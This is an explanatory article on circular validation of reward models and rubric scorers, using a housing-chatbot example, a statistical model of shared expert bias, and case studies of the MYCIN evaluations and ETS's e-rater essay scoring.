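# Circular validation of reward models: checking expert-written rules against the experts who wrote them

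## What circular validation is and why it inflates agreement

A reward model is a program that scores what an AI system does, so that developers can train the system towards high-scoring behaviour or choose between versions of it. Some reward models are neural networks trained on people's choices between answers, and others are sets of rules written by experts. Gehrmann (2025) points out in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models and the metrics used to evaluate AI systems both score the quality of generated content, and that both improve as their scores come closer to the judgments of expert human raters. Comparing a scorer with such judgments is one common way to validate it. The validation is circular when the raters are the people who wrote the rules, or people who share their outlook. The scores and ratings then come from the same perspective, so a mistake in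 that perspective affects both and looks like agreement.

Suppose a housing charity wants a chatbot to answer tenants' questions about disputes with landlords, and asks a housing lawyer to write the rules for scoring its answers. The lawyer writes a rubric, a list of criteria with weights: the answer cites the governing statute (5 points), gives the deadline for replying to the landlord (3), and avoids predicting how a court would rule (2). A language model reads each answer and ticks off the criteria; a model in this role goes by the name of LLM judge. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on medical and scientific questions in this way. One of their reward formulas is

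r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. A chatbot answer that cites the statute and avoids a prediction but forgets the deadline earns 7/10.

To test the rubric, the lawyer reads 200 answers and marks each good or bad. These marks are the reference labels, the human judgments that count as correct in the test. The rubric's result matches the lawyer's mark on 186 answers, and the charity reports 93 per cent agreement.

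One of the 200 answers cites the statute, gives the deadline and declines to predict the outcome. It scores 10/10 and the lawyer marks it good. Another gives the deadline but leaves out the statute, and tells the tenant that courts usually side with people whose heating has been off for a month. It scores 3/10 and the lawyer marks it bad. Both count as agreement between the score and the lawyer. Yet a tenant who has to decide by Friday whether to fight or move out may much prefer the second answer. Tenants are the stakeholders, the people whose wishes or interests the chatbot is there to serve, and none took part in the test. The lawyer may be right that such predictions do tenants more harm than good, but the 93 per cent agreement is not evidence for or against that.

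### Three questions behind one figure

An agreement figure like the lawyer's conflates three questions. Does the scorer apply the rules correctly? Does the wording of the rules match what their author meant? Does the author's view match stakeholder intent, meaning what stakeholders want the system to do or achieve?

Mistakes in application are the easiest to find. The LLM judge may tick "cites the governing statute" for an answer that cites a repealed one, and the lawyer who wrote the criterion can catch this by marking each criterion separately and comparing the results with the judge's. Faulty wording shows up when the lawyer judges whole answers. An answer that lists nine statutes, eight of them irrelevant, meets the criterion as written, but the lawyer marks it bad, sees the mismatch and redrafts the criterion. The lawyer is the best authority on both application and wording, since "correct"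 here means "as the author intended". On what tenants want, the lawyer has an informed opinion but no special authority, unless the lawyer is also the person the system serves. A test against the lawyer's labels can therefore settle whether the criteria are worded and applied as intended, but not whether they reflect what stakeholders want.

Even the check on the rubric's wording depends on how the lawyer labels the answers. A lawyer who consults the rubric while labeling may pass the nine-statute answer because it meets the rubric. The labels then come from applying the same rules by hand, so the test only checks whether the reward model applies those rules as the lawyer does.

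The usual precaution in machine learning is to test on held-out items, which here means having the lawyer label answers that weren't used to draft the rubric. This helps detect rules that fit the quirks of the twenty drafting cases and may fail on others. But it doesn't correct for the lawyer's dislike of predictions, which affects the new labels too. A larger held-out set only gives a more precise estimate of agreement with the lawyer.

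### Same person, same team, same profession, same guidelines

Circularity comes in degrees. It is strongest when the same person writes the rules and supplies the labels. A colleague from the same team makes different mistakes, but attended the meetings where the team decided what counted as a good answer. If the rules were written by lawyers, a lawyer from another firm did not attend those meetings but shares their training and their professional caution about promising results. Written guidelines can also produce agreement between people who have never met, since annotators who follow the same manual will agree on whatever it specifies.

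Checking a model against a different group of experts can change the result. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) reports an eleven-month study of the radiology department of an American hospital, where managers were evaluating five AI tools for reading medical images. Each tool had scored high against labels from qualified experts. The managers then ran their own trials, mostly using labels from the hospital's radiologists, and none of the five met expectations. One manager wondered whether a tool for estimating children's bone age had learned a different standard from the one taught in-house. New patients and new images could also explain part of the drop, so the study does not isolate the effect of changing the labellers. Trials that relied on radiologists' labels would also have missed any errors shared by the whole profession.

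*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) tested how shared guidelines affect agreement, using three commercial language models rather than people to grade pieces of writing. When each judge set out its own knowledge of the subject and wrote its own rubric, the scores of any two judges correlated at about 0.24 on average. When all three had to use the same five headings (content, style, structure, language, creativity) but still wrote their own criteria under them, the correlation rose to about 0.62. Most of the agreement therefore came from the shared headings. Sharing one complete rubric made little further difference, raising the correlation by 0.06 on one model's writing and lowering it by 0.05 on another's. The experiment covered the output of only two models. It also had no human labels, so the judges with separate rubrics may have been less accurate, or may have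 been measuring different but equally sensible things. Either way, high agreement under a common rubric comes partly from the rubric itself.

Adding raters helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of pairs of LLM judges in a group of ten. Ten such judges carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. This figure matches the standard formula for averaging correlated errors, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. By the same formula, any number of judges with that correlation would carry at most as much information as about 4.8 independent ones. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, ask researchers to validate model outputs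 against human judgment, but add that combining several judges and data sources raises confidence without proving that any one judge is valid.

The inflation can be seen directly when there is an answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used strong models to grade other models on questions with known answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same wrong answer. The effect was largest for models from the judge's own provider or family. The lawyer and the tenants have no answer key, so the same effect would go unnoticed in their case.

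### The arithmetic of shared bias

A small model makes the effect exact. Let T be an answer's value to the stakeholders, with variance t across answers. Let B, with variance b, be the experts' shared bias, the amount by which their view of an answer departs from that value. The rule score R and the reference label L each contain T and B, plus some noise of their own with variance e:

R = T + B + noise in the score

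L = T + B + noise in the label

The noise in the score might come from an LLM judge's misreadings, and the noise in the label from a tired afternoon. All the terms are independent of one another. A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of two standard deviations. R and L have T and B in common, so their covariance is t + b, and each has variance t + b + e. Hence

corr(R, L) = (t + b) / (t + b + e)

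R and T have only T in common, so their covariance is t, and

corr(R, T) = t / √(t(t + b + e)) = √(t / (t + b + e))

The first correlation is the agreement that the experts can measure. The second is what the stakeholders care about, and b appears only in its denominator. With t = 1 and e = 0.2, raising b from 1 to 3 lifts agreement from 0.91 to 0.95 but cuts the correlation with stakeholder value from 0.67 to 0.49. With no bias, agreement is 0.83 and the correlation with stakeholder value is 0.91, so the unbiased experts produce the lowest agreement of the three. A strong common bias raises agreement because it spreads out the scores and the labels in the same way, and a fixed amount of noise is smaller relative to that wider spread.

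More data of the same kind cannot help. Pairs of scores and labels give an estimate of the sum t + b and of e, and never of t and b apart. The two correlations stand in a simple relation:

corr(R, T)² = corr(R, L) × t / (t + b)

Agreement supplies the first factor on the right. The second factor is the share of the experts' common view that reflects stakeholder value. Estimating it requires an independent criterion, which is evidence about an answer's worth whose errors do not come from the rule authors' perspective, such as whether the tenants who followed the advice kept their homes. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels that people and language models produce together, considers two explanations for an observed agreement, a correct label or a shared bias, and updates their odds as further judgments arrive.

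Psychologists who study testing have long distinguished the two correlations as reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently a measurement repeats. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, gives the classical definition: the proportion of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between people and not from errors of measurement. "True" here covers whatever repeats, including B, so the agreement formula above is a reliability coefficient. Validity is how far a score supports the interpretation placed on it. The theory of validity is much richer than one correlation, but in this model corr(R, T) can stand in for it. A judge that always picked the first of two answers would be perfectly consistent, but its verdicts would not be valid judgments of the answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*,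 found a similar gap among 21 LLM judges that compared pairs of answers. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for consistency with their own earlier verdicts, yet strongly favoured one position in the pair whatever the answers were.

The model rests on assumptions, and the one that matters most is that the score and the label carry the whole of the same bias. Suppose instead that each carries a bias of variance b and that the two biases correlate at ρ. Agreement becomes (t + ρb) / (t + b + e), while the correlation with stakeholder value stays as it was. With t = 1 and e = 0.2 again:

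| Bias variance b | Agreement, ρ = 1 | Agreement, ρ = 0.5 | Agreement, ρ = 0 | Correlation with stakeholder value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

The columns correspond roughly to the degrees of circularity, from the author's own labels on the left to labels from people with an unrelated outlook on the right. Agreement rises with bias only while ρ exceeds t / (t + e), which is 0.83 in this example. Below that, agreement falls as bias grows, so a lower figure can indicate bias. If a team replaces its own labellers with outsiders and agreement falls from 0.91 to 0.45, the rubric is unchanged, but the team has a better idea of its quality.

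Other departures from these assumptions change the numbers more than the conclusion. If the experts exaggerate what stakeholders already want, T and B correlate positively and validity falls less. At b = 1 and a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.84 instead of 0.67. If the experts mark down what stakeholders value and the correlation is −0.5, validity drops to 0.46. A bias that adds the same amount to every answer has no variance, so it doesn't change either correlation, though it would distort any pass mark. Averaging the labels of five like-minded experts cuts the label noise to a fifth and raises agreement at b = 1 from 0.91 to 0.94, with no change in the rule. The formulas describe a fixed set of answers, but training a system on R changes which answers it produces.

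Two experts can also disagree for systematic reasons, not just because of random noise. Murphy and DeShon (2000) objected in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* that raters differ in systematic ways, so agreement between them can overstate or understate reliability. Two supervisors who look for different things may each be perfectly consistent and still disagree.

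### Older relatives of the problem

Psychologists who study hiring met this problem decades before anyone trained a chatbot. They validate a selection test by comparing its scores with a criterion, often a supervisor's rating of how the person later does the job. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, gives the standard example of how this can go wrong. A supervisor learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decisions. The rating may reflect the score as much as the decisions, which makes the test look better than it is. This is called criterion contamination, and it belongs to a list of faults that goes back to a 1950 paper by Brogden and Taylor. Two others on the list fit the housing lawyer fairly well: criterion deficiency, which means leaving out something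 that matters, and criterion distortion, which means giving the parts the wrong weights. Gottfredson explains that the difficulty persists because a selection test can be checked against a criterion, but there is generally no "ultimate" standard for checking the criterion itself.

In medicine the corresponding fault is incorporation bias, which arises when the result of a diagnostic test helps decide who counts as having the disease. Worster and Carpenter (2008), in *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, discuss a study of whether X-rays and CT scans can reveal a blocked shunt, a tube that drains fluid from a child's brain. The study counted a shunt as faulty if the neurosurgeon decided to operate, but the neurosurgeons had looked at the scans before deciding. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*,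 observe that such a study measures how well the test predicts the doctor's diagnosis, which is not the question it was meant to answer.

Keeping the two readings separate prevents contamination and incorporation. Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a test's efficacy may look falsely high unless investigators interpret the test and establish the true diagnosis independently. For a rubric, this means that experts label without seeing the scores or the criteria. This blinding stops the score from influencing the label, but it doesn't remove B, because an expert who has never seen the rubric's output still holds the opinions that went into the rubric.

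A closer medical parallel to shared bias is what Kohn and colleagues call imperfect gold standard bias, where the reference test makes errors of its own. In their whooping cough example, 27 of 212 patients with severe coughing fits truly had the infection. A genetic test detected 10 of the 27, a sensitivity of 37 per cent. Bacterial culture, the traditional standard, detected 8. The genetic test was positive in 5 of those 8, so a study that took culture as the truth would have reported a sensitivity of 62.5 per cent. That estimate would have been inflated because the two tests tended to miss the same patients, even though neither influenced the other. When the errors of test and standard are independent, the imperfect standard makes the test look worse than it is, but Kohn and colleagues consider that situation less common.

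Both medical papers also point out that a poor result from a biased study is still informative if the bias could only have improved it. In the shunt research, X-rays showed poor sensitivity even against surgeons who had used them, which could only have made the X-rays look better. The same reasoning applies to a rubric that fails to match its own author. In the model above, validity cannot exceed the square root of agreement as long as the labels are no noisier than the scores, so an agreement of 0.5 limits validity to at most 0.71, whatever the stakeholders turn out to want.

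## MYCIN: expert rules judged by colleagues and then by outsiders

MYCIN was a computer program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious infections. A team at Stanford University built it in the 1970s from the knowledge of Stanford specialists, and then evaluated it three times. Close colleagues of those specialists judged the first test. In the second, half the judges came from Stanford and half from elsewhere. In the third, all the judges came from other institutions and did not know that a computer had written any of the prescriptions.

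### From a specialist's judgment to a rule

A laboratory often needs a day or two to identify the organism behind an infection, and a very sick patient can't wait that long. The doctor has to estimate the likely organisms from early results and the patient's history, and choose drugs that cover them. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (1984), a chapter of the builders' own book, describes how they put specialists' method for doing this into MYCIN. Stanley Cohen, Stanford's chief of clinical pharmacology, and Stanton Axline, a physician in its infectious disease division, stated rules at project meetings. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student who had taken up artificial intelligence, quickly returned with a working program that showed the two doctors the results of their rules.

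Cohen gives a typical rule in *Biomedical Knowledge Engineering and Infectious Diseases*, a 1977 grant application. Paraphrased, the rule is that if the organism is rod-shaped, gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of the book, shows someone typing in a stricter version, in which the organism must also have come from the blood and probably have entered through the gut. The strength rises to 0.9, which the person supplied as an opinion on a scale of 1 to 10. By 1977 MYCIN had about 400 rules. To identify an organism, the program checked the conditions of each rule that could name one and prompted the doctor for any fact that it could not work out from other rules.

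The team refined the rules in a loop. An expert ran the program on new cases until its advice seemed wrong, then the team changed the rules and reran old cases to check that nothing else had broken. By 1973 the team had run about a hundred cases of bacteremia, a bacterial infection of the blood. Cohen and Axline grew more and more impressed with the recommendations, which was to be expected because they kept correcting the program until it agreed with them. They also encouraged the team to set up a formal experiment.

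MYCIN's rules produced advice, but Cohen also proposed that hospitals use MYCIN to review their doctors' prescribing, as a "perfectly repeatable, objective standard". That role is close to a reward model's, which is to score the output of another system. Whether MYCIN deserved to be a standard depended on the evaluations.

### Colleagues first, then a mixed panel

For his 1974 thesis, Shortliffe asked five faculty members and fellows from Stanford's infectious disease division to review MYCIN's advice on 15 cases. Each ran one case at the terminal and read printouts of the other 14. *The Problem of Evaluation* (1984), the builders' account of the three MYCIN evaluations, reports an approval rating of just under 75 per cent.

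Axline worked in the same division, and critics objected that the reviewers came from the place where the program was developed. Prescribing habits and the drugs that kill particular bacteria vary by region, so advice that suits Stanford may be wrong elsewhere. The reviewers also knew they were judging a computer, and the builders saw signs that they held it to a stricter standard than a human consultant. Shared habits would have raised the score and suspicion of computers would have lowered it, but nobody could estimate by how much. Nobody knew what score a good doctor would have received, either.

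The second study began in January 1976, with five nationally recognised authorities from outside Stanford and five Stanford fellows. The team sent each expert summaries of 15 consecutive patients with positive blood cultures. On the forms, the team asked for the expert's own diagnosis and treatment before showing MYCIN's. Some experts took more than a year to reply. When nine of the ten had answered, Cohen reported preliminary results for the 11 patients for whom MYCIN had recommended treatment. MYCIN's treatment was identical to the expert's own in 12 per cent of the 99 comparisons, and either identical or an acceptable alternative in 75 per cent. A majority of the experts found it identical or acceptable in 10 of the 11 cases (90.9 per cent).

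The highest of these figures depends heavily on how approvals were counted. If nine experts each approved three quarters of treatments at random, a majority would approve about 95 per cent of them. The lowest figure is harsh because it counts a choice between two nearly equivalent drugs as a disagreement. Even so, pairs of experts chose identical treatments 35 per cent of the time, almost three times as often as an expert matched MYCIN. Cohen's figures combine the Stanford fellows with the outsiders, so they can't show whether colleagues judged more leniently. Cohen thought the ideal question was whether experts approved of MYCIN at least as often as they approved of one another, but answering it would have required a second round of forms.

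### Judges who did not know

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) came closer to answering that question by having the same judges rate MYCIN and doctors. By then the team had extended the program to meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made up a tenth set of prescriptions.

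Eight specialists at other institutions, all of whom had published on treating meningitis, then received the ten prescriptions for each case in random order and in a uniform format. They were told to write down their own recommendation first, then mark each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The first two categories counted as acceptable. With eight judges and ten cases, each prescriber received 80 ratings.

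| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases approved by a majority | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
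| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, but its lead over the best-rated faculty specialist was only two ratings out of 80. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the builders' book, concludes only that outside experts disagreed with MYCIN no more often than with the Stanford specialists. The student ranked last, which suggests that the ratings tracked medical competence at least roughly.

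Blinding kept the judges' attitudes to computers from affecting their ratings. One reviewer in the second study had objected that the computer lacked an adequate sense of how sick the patient was, and a judge who can't tell which prescription came from a computer can't mark it down for that. But blinded judges from Stanford would still have shared Stanford's prescribing habits. Outside judges had learned to prescribe elsewhere and had not sat in the meetings where Cohen and Axline settled the rules. The human prescriptions were a third improvement and perhaps the most useful, because they provided a baseline for the 65 per cent.

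The five faculty specialists in the comparison still worked at Stanford, as did the people who wrote MYCIN's rules. A local habit that outsiders disliked could therefore have lowered both MYCIN's score and the faculty's, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Yu and colleagues state that none of the Stanford prescribers was associated with the project. Yet they thank Thomas Merigan, the head of the infectious disease division, among the participating specialists, and Cohen had recruited him for his expertise when the project began. Merigan was presumably one of the prescribers, since the judges all came from elsewhere. His involvement would not have affected the judges' independence, but it would make the faculty a less separate benchmark than it appears.

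The judges often disagreed with one another. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalysed the ratings in 1979 and found that two judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable 59 per cent of the time on average. The judges had accepted 428 of the 800 prescriptions, and two people accepting that share at random would agree about half the time. Their agreement was so close to chance that a shared professional outlook can't have inflated it much.

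Letsinger also scored the judges by matching each judge's own choice to a prescription on the list and using the other judges' ratings of it. Four of the eight judges scored higher than every prescriber, including MYCIN. MYCIN's builders suspected that some judges had looked at the ten prescriptions before making their own choices, which would have given those judges an advantage over the Stanford doctors.

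### Why 75 and 65 per cent are not comparable

The drop from 75 to 65 per cent does not show how far friendly judges had inflated the earlier scores, because the studies differed in several ways. The third study covered a different disease and used deliberately difficult cases, whereas the second used consecutive patients. Yu and colleagues thought that more routine cases would have produced more consensus. The judges also changed, as did what they knew about the source of the advice. MYCIN's builders had originally wanted a majority of experts to approve at least 90 per cent of cases before releasing it for clinical use. In the third study, no Stanford faculty specialist won majority approval in more than half of the cases.

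The figures are inconsistent even within one study. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that a majority of experts approved 75 per cent of cases in the second study. In Cohen's preliminary count, 75 per cent of individual ratings were approvals, and majorities approved 91 per cent of cases. The tenth expert's late answers may account for the difference, or the builders may have mixed up the two ways of counting.

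### Expert opinion or patient outcome

MYCIN's builders considered two gold standards, or ways to decide which answer counts as correct in a test. One was whatever eventually turned out to be right for the patient. The other was what a human expert would call right, given the same information as the program. They relied mainly on the second because later findings can make advice look wrong even when it was reasonable on the evidence. For example, MYCIN might recommend drugs that cover four plausible bacteria, and the laboratory might then find a fifth, so rare that none of the experts on the case expected it. Recovery is also an unreliable test, because some patients die under the best treatment and others improve despite the wrong drugs. The builders therefore counted MYCIN's advice as correct whenever it matched the experts' opinion, even if both later proved mistaken.

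This argument is good for a single patient but weaker for a thousand, because luck tends to even out over large numbers. If patients treated on MYCIN's advice had died less often than similar patients treated without it, a few rare bacteria would not explain the difference. Such a comparison would have required doctors to use the program on the wards. The team had intended to test it there but never did, and retired the infectious disease rules in 1978.

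The third study also checked whether the prescribed drugs would have worked against the organism eventually identified, a measure that depended less on opinion. MYCIN's drugs missed no treatable organism in the ten cases. The doctors' results on this check did not match the judges' ratings. The best-rated faculty specialist missed a treatable organism once, while the worst-rated missed none. Ten cases are too few to draw much from this difference, and five of the study's seven misses came from a single patient with tuberculosis.

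Coverage is also an incomplete criterion, as Yu and colleagues recognised, because a doctor can meet it by prescribing several drugs at once. The county hospital's doctors met it in every case, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight a single drug or none would have been enough. A score based only on coverage would reward these prescriptions without counting the toxic effects of the extra drugs.

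### What the outside specialists shared

MYCIN failed to win a majority in three cases, and in each it had prescribed penicillin alone. Many of the judges wanted a combination of drugs, and in one case, of meningococcal meningitis, they split four against four. By the coverage check, penicillin would have been effective in all three. The judges could still have been right to want a second drug, since they had to decide before anyone knew the organism. But a second drug can also add side effects, and patients have a stake in that tradeoff, which only infectious disease specialists weighed here. Replacing Stanford's judges with eight specialists from other cities removed local bias, but the new judges could still share any tendency in the specialty as a whole to give too many drugs or too few.

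Cohen's grant application has the same limitation. It proposed watching for when experts stopped changing the rules, as a sign of consensus. Because a consensus could still be wrong, it also proposed asking other experts as a safeguard.

The ratings also left out the doctors who were supposed to use the program. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that the team ended up designing largely for physicians outside universities, whom it did not meet from day to day. MYCIN usually asked 50 or 60 questions in a consultation, and clinicians preferred to phone a specialist. There had been a hint of this in the second study, where only one of the nine experts saw "considerable" present use for MYCIN as a clinical tool, although most of their ratings of its treatments were favourable. The builders had believed that proven need and performance would be enough to get doctors to adopt it, but later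 called that belief naive.

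## Automated essay scoring: agreement with raters and evidence from outside the test

E-rater is a program that scores essays by predicting the marks trained human readers would give them. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produces the TOEFL test of English and the GRE test for applicants to graduate school, has used it since 1999. MYCIN's builders never compared its advice with how patients fared. A similar comparison is easier for a writing test, because test-takers also write coursework that their teachers grade.

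### From readers' marks to a formula

Automated essay scoring goes back to the 1960s, when Ellis Page had at least four experts mark 276 high school essays and then looked for features a computer could count that would predict the marks. Page settled on thirty, including the number of apostrophes. According to Blood, in *Automated Essay Scoring*, essay length had the most weight, and the program's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.71. Page did not mind whether the features made sense to a writing teacher, as long as they predicted the marks.

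*Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000) describes the first version of e-rater, which worked in much the same way but with better features. Readers trained on ETS's scoring guide mark at least 250 essays on one topic. The program extracts 50 to 60 features from each essay, such as the number of subordinate clauses, phrases like "in conclusion" that signal structure, and how closely the vocabulary resembles that of high-scoring essays. A regression picks the 8 to 12 features that best predict the readers' marks and gives each a weight. To score a new essay, the program adds up the weighted features and rounds the total to a whole number from 0 to 6.

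An automated essay scorer's weights are fitted to marks from readers trained on a scoring guide, so they indirectly reflect the guide. The rule authors are therefore the people who wrote the guide, and the readers supply the reference labels. The stakeholders include the students and the universities that decide whom to admit.

Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe the second version of e-rater, which uses only about ten features and can take its weights from experts' judgment. They tested it on more than 25,000 essays from ten testing programmes. Two readers had marked each essay. Attali and Burstein fitted the weights to the first reader's marks and compared e-rater's scores with the second reader's. In nine of the ten programmes, e-rater agreed with the second reader at least as well as the first reader did.

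The second reader's marks did not influence the weights, but they were for the same essays, so this was not a full held-out test. Both readers had also learned to mark from the same kind of guide. If that kind of guide undervalues arguments without signposting, both readers will mark them down and e-rater will learn to do the same.

Agreement figures also depend on whether marks one point apart count as agreement. In the GRE data that Powers and colleagues studied, two readers gave the same mark 68 per cent of the time, and e-rater matched a reader 48 per cent of the time. Allowing a difference of one point raises these figures to 99 and 94 per cent, which look almost equal. Two marks chosen at random on a six-point scale would fall within one point of each other 44 per cent of the time.

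The most impressive figure for e-rater is a correlation of 0.97 with human marks, which Blood and other reviewers cite from Attali and Burstein. It estimates how closely the two would correlate if neither contained random error. Attali and Burstein based it on almost 2,000 students who had each written two essays. E-rater's scores on a student's two essays correlated at 0.59, and the average marks of two readers at 0.58. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of these two reliabilities, so 0.97 corresponds to an observed correlation of only about 0.57. Because the correction removes only random error, a figure of 0.97 means that e-rater and the readers consistently reward nearly the same things, which may include shared biases.

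Attali and Burstein, e-rater's developers, also did not think agreement with readers was enough to make a scoring system valid. They point out that a program that measured only length could agree with readers almost as well as another reader would, and write, "Clearly, such a system is not valid." E-rater's critics agree with them on this point. Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* cites them while arguing against automated scoring altogether.

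Human readers can also agree on scores for different reasons. Blood recounts a 2001 study by Ling Shi in which native and non-native speakers of English marked essays at a Chinese university. The two groups gave similar scores, but the native speakers justified theirs mostly by content and language, while the non-native speakers mostly cited organisation and length.

### What a writing score ought to predict

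Writing ability is a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly, and no single criterion captures all of it. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that researchers should validate a measure of a construct by setting out a network of relations it should have with other things, then checking them. For example, students with high writing scores should do better in courses that require essays, be somewhat more likely to have published something, and be only a little better at mathematics. These predictions rest on a theory of writing as well as on the test, so if one fails, either the theory or the test may be wrong.

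Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this into a procedure in 1959. They proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing the correlations. Suppose that trained readers mark a set of timed essays for writing and for reasoning, and that the students' instructors rate them on the same two traits. The figures below are invented:

| | Writing, essay | Reasoning, essay | Writing, instructor |
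|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, essay | 0.75 | | |
| Writing, instructor | 0.45 | 0.38 | |
| Reasoning, instructor | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Writing marks from the essay correlate at 0.45 with instructors' ratings of writing, and the corresponding figure for reasoning is 0.42. These are respectable figures for what Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity. But writing measured by one method correlates almost as strongly with reasoning measured by the other, at 0.36 or 0.38, so the measures hardly separate the two traits. When the same readers mark both traits, the correlation rises to 0.75, so the method affects the marks more than the trait does. Readers who like an essay apparently give it higher marks on everything.

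Campbell and Fiske also put reliability and validity on a single scale. Agreement between two attempts to measure a trait is reliability when the methods are very similar and validity when they are very different. When e-rater and a reader score the same essay under the same guide, their agreement falls near the reliability end.

Real figures can look better than the invented ones. Powers and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which a later version of Page's program scored essays by prospective teachers. The program's scores correlated at 0.47 with a multiple-choice test of writing, 0.39 with reading and 0.30 with mathematics. Human marks correlated at 0.45, 0.43 and 0.36 with the same tests. Both sets are in the right order, with writing highest and mathematics lowest, and the gap between writing and mathematics was larger for the program (0.17) than for the human readers (0.09).

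Samuel Messick, a psychologist at ETS, distinguished two threats to a measure of a construct. The measure may leave out part of the construct, or it may be affected by something else. These threats resemble criterion deficiency and criterion contamination in research on hiring. *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores* (Barkaoui and Woodworth, 2023) collects examples of both. Content explained only 1 to 6 per cent of the variance in scores from Criterion, an ETS teaching tool based on e-rater. In another experiment, changing the order of sentences and the truth of statements did not change an automated score.

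Essay length is often suspected as the source of the other threat. Barkaoui and Woodworth report that length accounted for about 60 per cent of the variance in e-rater's scores in one study, and for 85 per cent in a study of a rival program, IntelliMetric. E-rater's second version does not count words as a separate feature, but its two most heavily weighted features are both related to length. Organisation depends on how many of the expected parts an essay has, and development depends on the average length of those parts.

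It is less clear whether length is irrelevant to the quality of an essay. Fluent writers produce more in half an hour, and developing an argument takes space. Human raters also give longer essays higher scores, so we can't use agreement with them to tell how much of the credit for length is deserved.

### From a score to a decision

Michael Kane's approach to validation starts from what someone wants to do with a score and lays out the steps needed to get there. Each step is an inference that needs its own evidence. For an essay test used in admissions, the chain looks roughly like this:

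| Inference | What it assumes | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The guide rewards the right things, and the scorer follows it | Agreement with readers; reviews of the guide |
| Generalisation | Another topic would have produced a similar score | Scores on two essays by the same student |
| Extrapolation | The score reflects writing outside the test | Coursework, instructors' ratings |
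| Decision | Using the score leads to good admissions | Later grades; effects on students and teaching |

High agreement supports the half of the scoring inference that says the program follows the guide, but the rest of the chain of inferences could still fail. Blood also concludes that nobody can validate an essay scorer without specifying its use. A program that ranks applicants well enough for admissions may be useless to a teacher who wants to tell students what to fix.

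Some of ETS's research follows this plan. Enright and Quinlan (2010), in *Complementing Human Judgment of Essays Written by English Language Learners*, organised the case for pairing e-rater with a human reader around separate inferences. Haberman (2011), in *Use of e-rater in Scoring of the TOEFL iBT Writing Test*, considered changing what the program predicts, such as to a student's marks on a different form of the test. That would shift the target from one essay to the student's writing more generally, which helps with generalisation, but the marks would still come from readers using the same guide.

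### Coursework, instructors and the students themselves

Sara Cushing Weigle tested the extrapolation step for TOEFL essays around 2010. She compared human and e-rater scores with students' assessments of their own writing, their instructors' assessments, and independent ratings of writing the students had done outside the test. The correlations were "moderate but consistent" and differed little between e-rater and human readers. E-rater was also more consistent across essay topics than individual readers.

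Barkaoui and Woodworth later described the same scores as "highly correlated" with the outside evidence, which is stronger than Weigle's own wording. The similarity between e-rater and the readers is good evidence that the program is no worse than a reader as a guide to students' other writing. The moderate correlation also means that both scores miss much of what instructors and students report.

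The main sample in the GRE study by Powers and colleagues was about 900 prospective graduate students, who each wrote two essays, one giving their view on an issue and one criticising an argument. They also submitted two pieces of undergraduate coursework and reported their grades and other experience of writing. The table shows how each indicator correlated with the marks given by two readers per essay and with e-rater's scores.

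| Indicator | Two readers | E-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Coursework, marked by trained essay readers | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Grades in courses with a lot of writing | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Self-comparison with peers | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Reported success with kinds of writing | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Reported success with writing processes | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Overall grades | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Coursework, marked by the professors who taught the courses | 0.16 | 0.12 |
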